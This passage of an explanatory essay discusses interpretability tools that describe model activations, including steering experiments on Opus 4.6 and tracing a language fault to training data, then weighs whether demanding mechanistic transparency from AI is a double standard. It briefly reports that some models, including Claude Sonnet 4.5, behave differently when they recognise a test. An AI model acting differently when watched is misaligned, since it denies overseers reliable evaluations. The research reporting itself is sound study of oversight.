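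A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. If a text is about a historical dynasty, the description might name a king whom the text never mentions, and this false detail may still help the second copy rebuild an activation related to the dynasty. The researchers found that descriptions tend to get the theme right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

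They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. At the end of the line about the man who grabbed a carrot, the description of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then finished the poem with lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd.

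In another case, the descriptions led the researchers to a fault they could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then searched the training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in its original language.

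It is harder to confirm whether a model thinks it is being tested, because nobody can look up the right answer. The researchers instead checked that the descriptions mentioned tests more often during actual tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made a test more realistic. This supports using the tool to compare sets of conversations, but any single description could still be wrong.

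### Do we ask more of models than of people?

John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that people who demand full transparency from algorithms apply a double standard. A judge explains a sentence by giving reasons, and nobody asks what the judge's neurons were doing. They proposed that we expect the same kind of explanation from algorithms. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar argument in Geneva in 2024. He said that nobody understands a person's brain neuron by neuron, but we know that people can follow rules, and we can ask them to explain themselves.

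Given the evidence on self-reports, asking people or models about their own thinking is the weakest part of this argument. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI* relies more on behaviour. Employers put people in charge of dangerous work because of how they perform, and doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without fully knowing how they work. The paper proposes judging any method of understanding a model by how well it predicts behaviour in increasingly unfamiliar situations. In a small trial on one of Google's Gemma models, a probe of the activations did no better than chance on unfamiliar questions, with an error score of 0.501, while predictions based on the model's behaviour scored 0.104. Probes do not always fail on unfamiliar inputs, since the classifier that Google DeepMind trained on raw activations handled unfamiliar requests well, but looking inside a model does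 not guarantee a better prediction.

One reply is that other people are built like us. An adult who says that they carried the one probably did, because most people learned to add that way. The same sentence from Claude is much weaker evidence of how it added. The position paper answers that brains and language models share computational principles, and cites a correlation of 0.79 between the two when they predict the next word. But such a correlation can arise without a shared mechanism. Even among the simulated fly brains with identical wiring, some detected motion about equally well through different mechanisms.

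We also have far more experience with people than with models, and doctors have used lithium for decades. Being in a trial does not change how lithium acts, whereas some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, behave differently when they recognise a test. Models also change quickly. Whatever OpenAI's staff had learned about reading Sol's reasoning became less useful when Astra replaced it.

The third difference is accountability. A surgeon can lose their licence for lying about an operation, and that threat gives others some reason to believe them. It is unclear what comparable threat would work on a model. Courts and regulators can punish the company that made it, but the company then needs its own reasons to trust the model. Those reasons need to be stronger than a hospital's reasons to trust one surgeon, because every copy of the model has the same faults.

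Zerilli and Altman are right that requiring a complete mechanistic account before using a system would be unreasonable, since no person could meet that requirement. But wanting more than a model's own word is not a double standard, because we already check people in other ways when a mistake could be very serious. That is why airliners carry flight recorders and companies have outside auditors.
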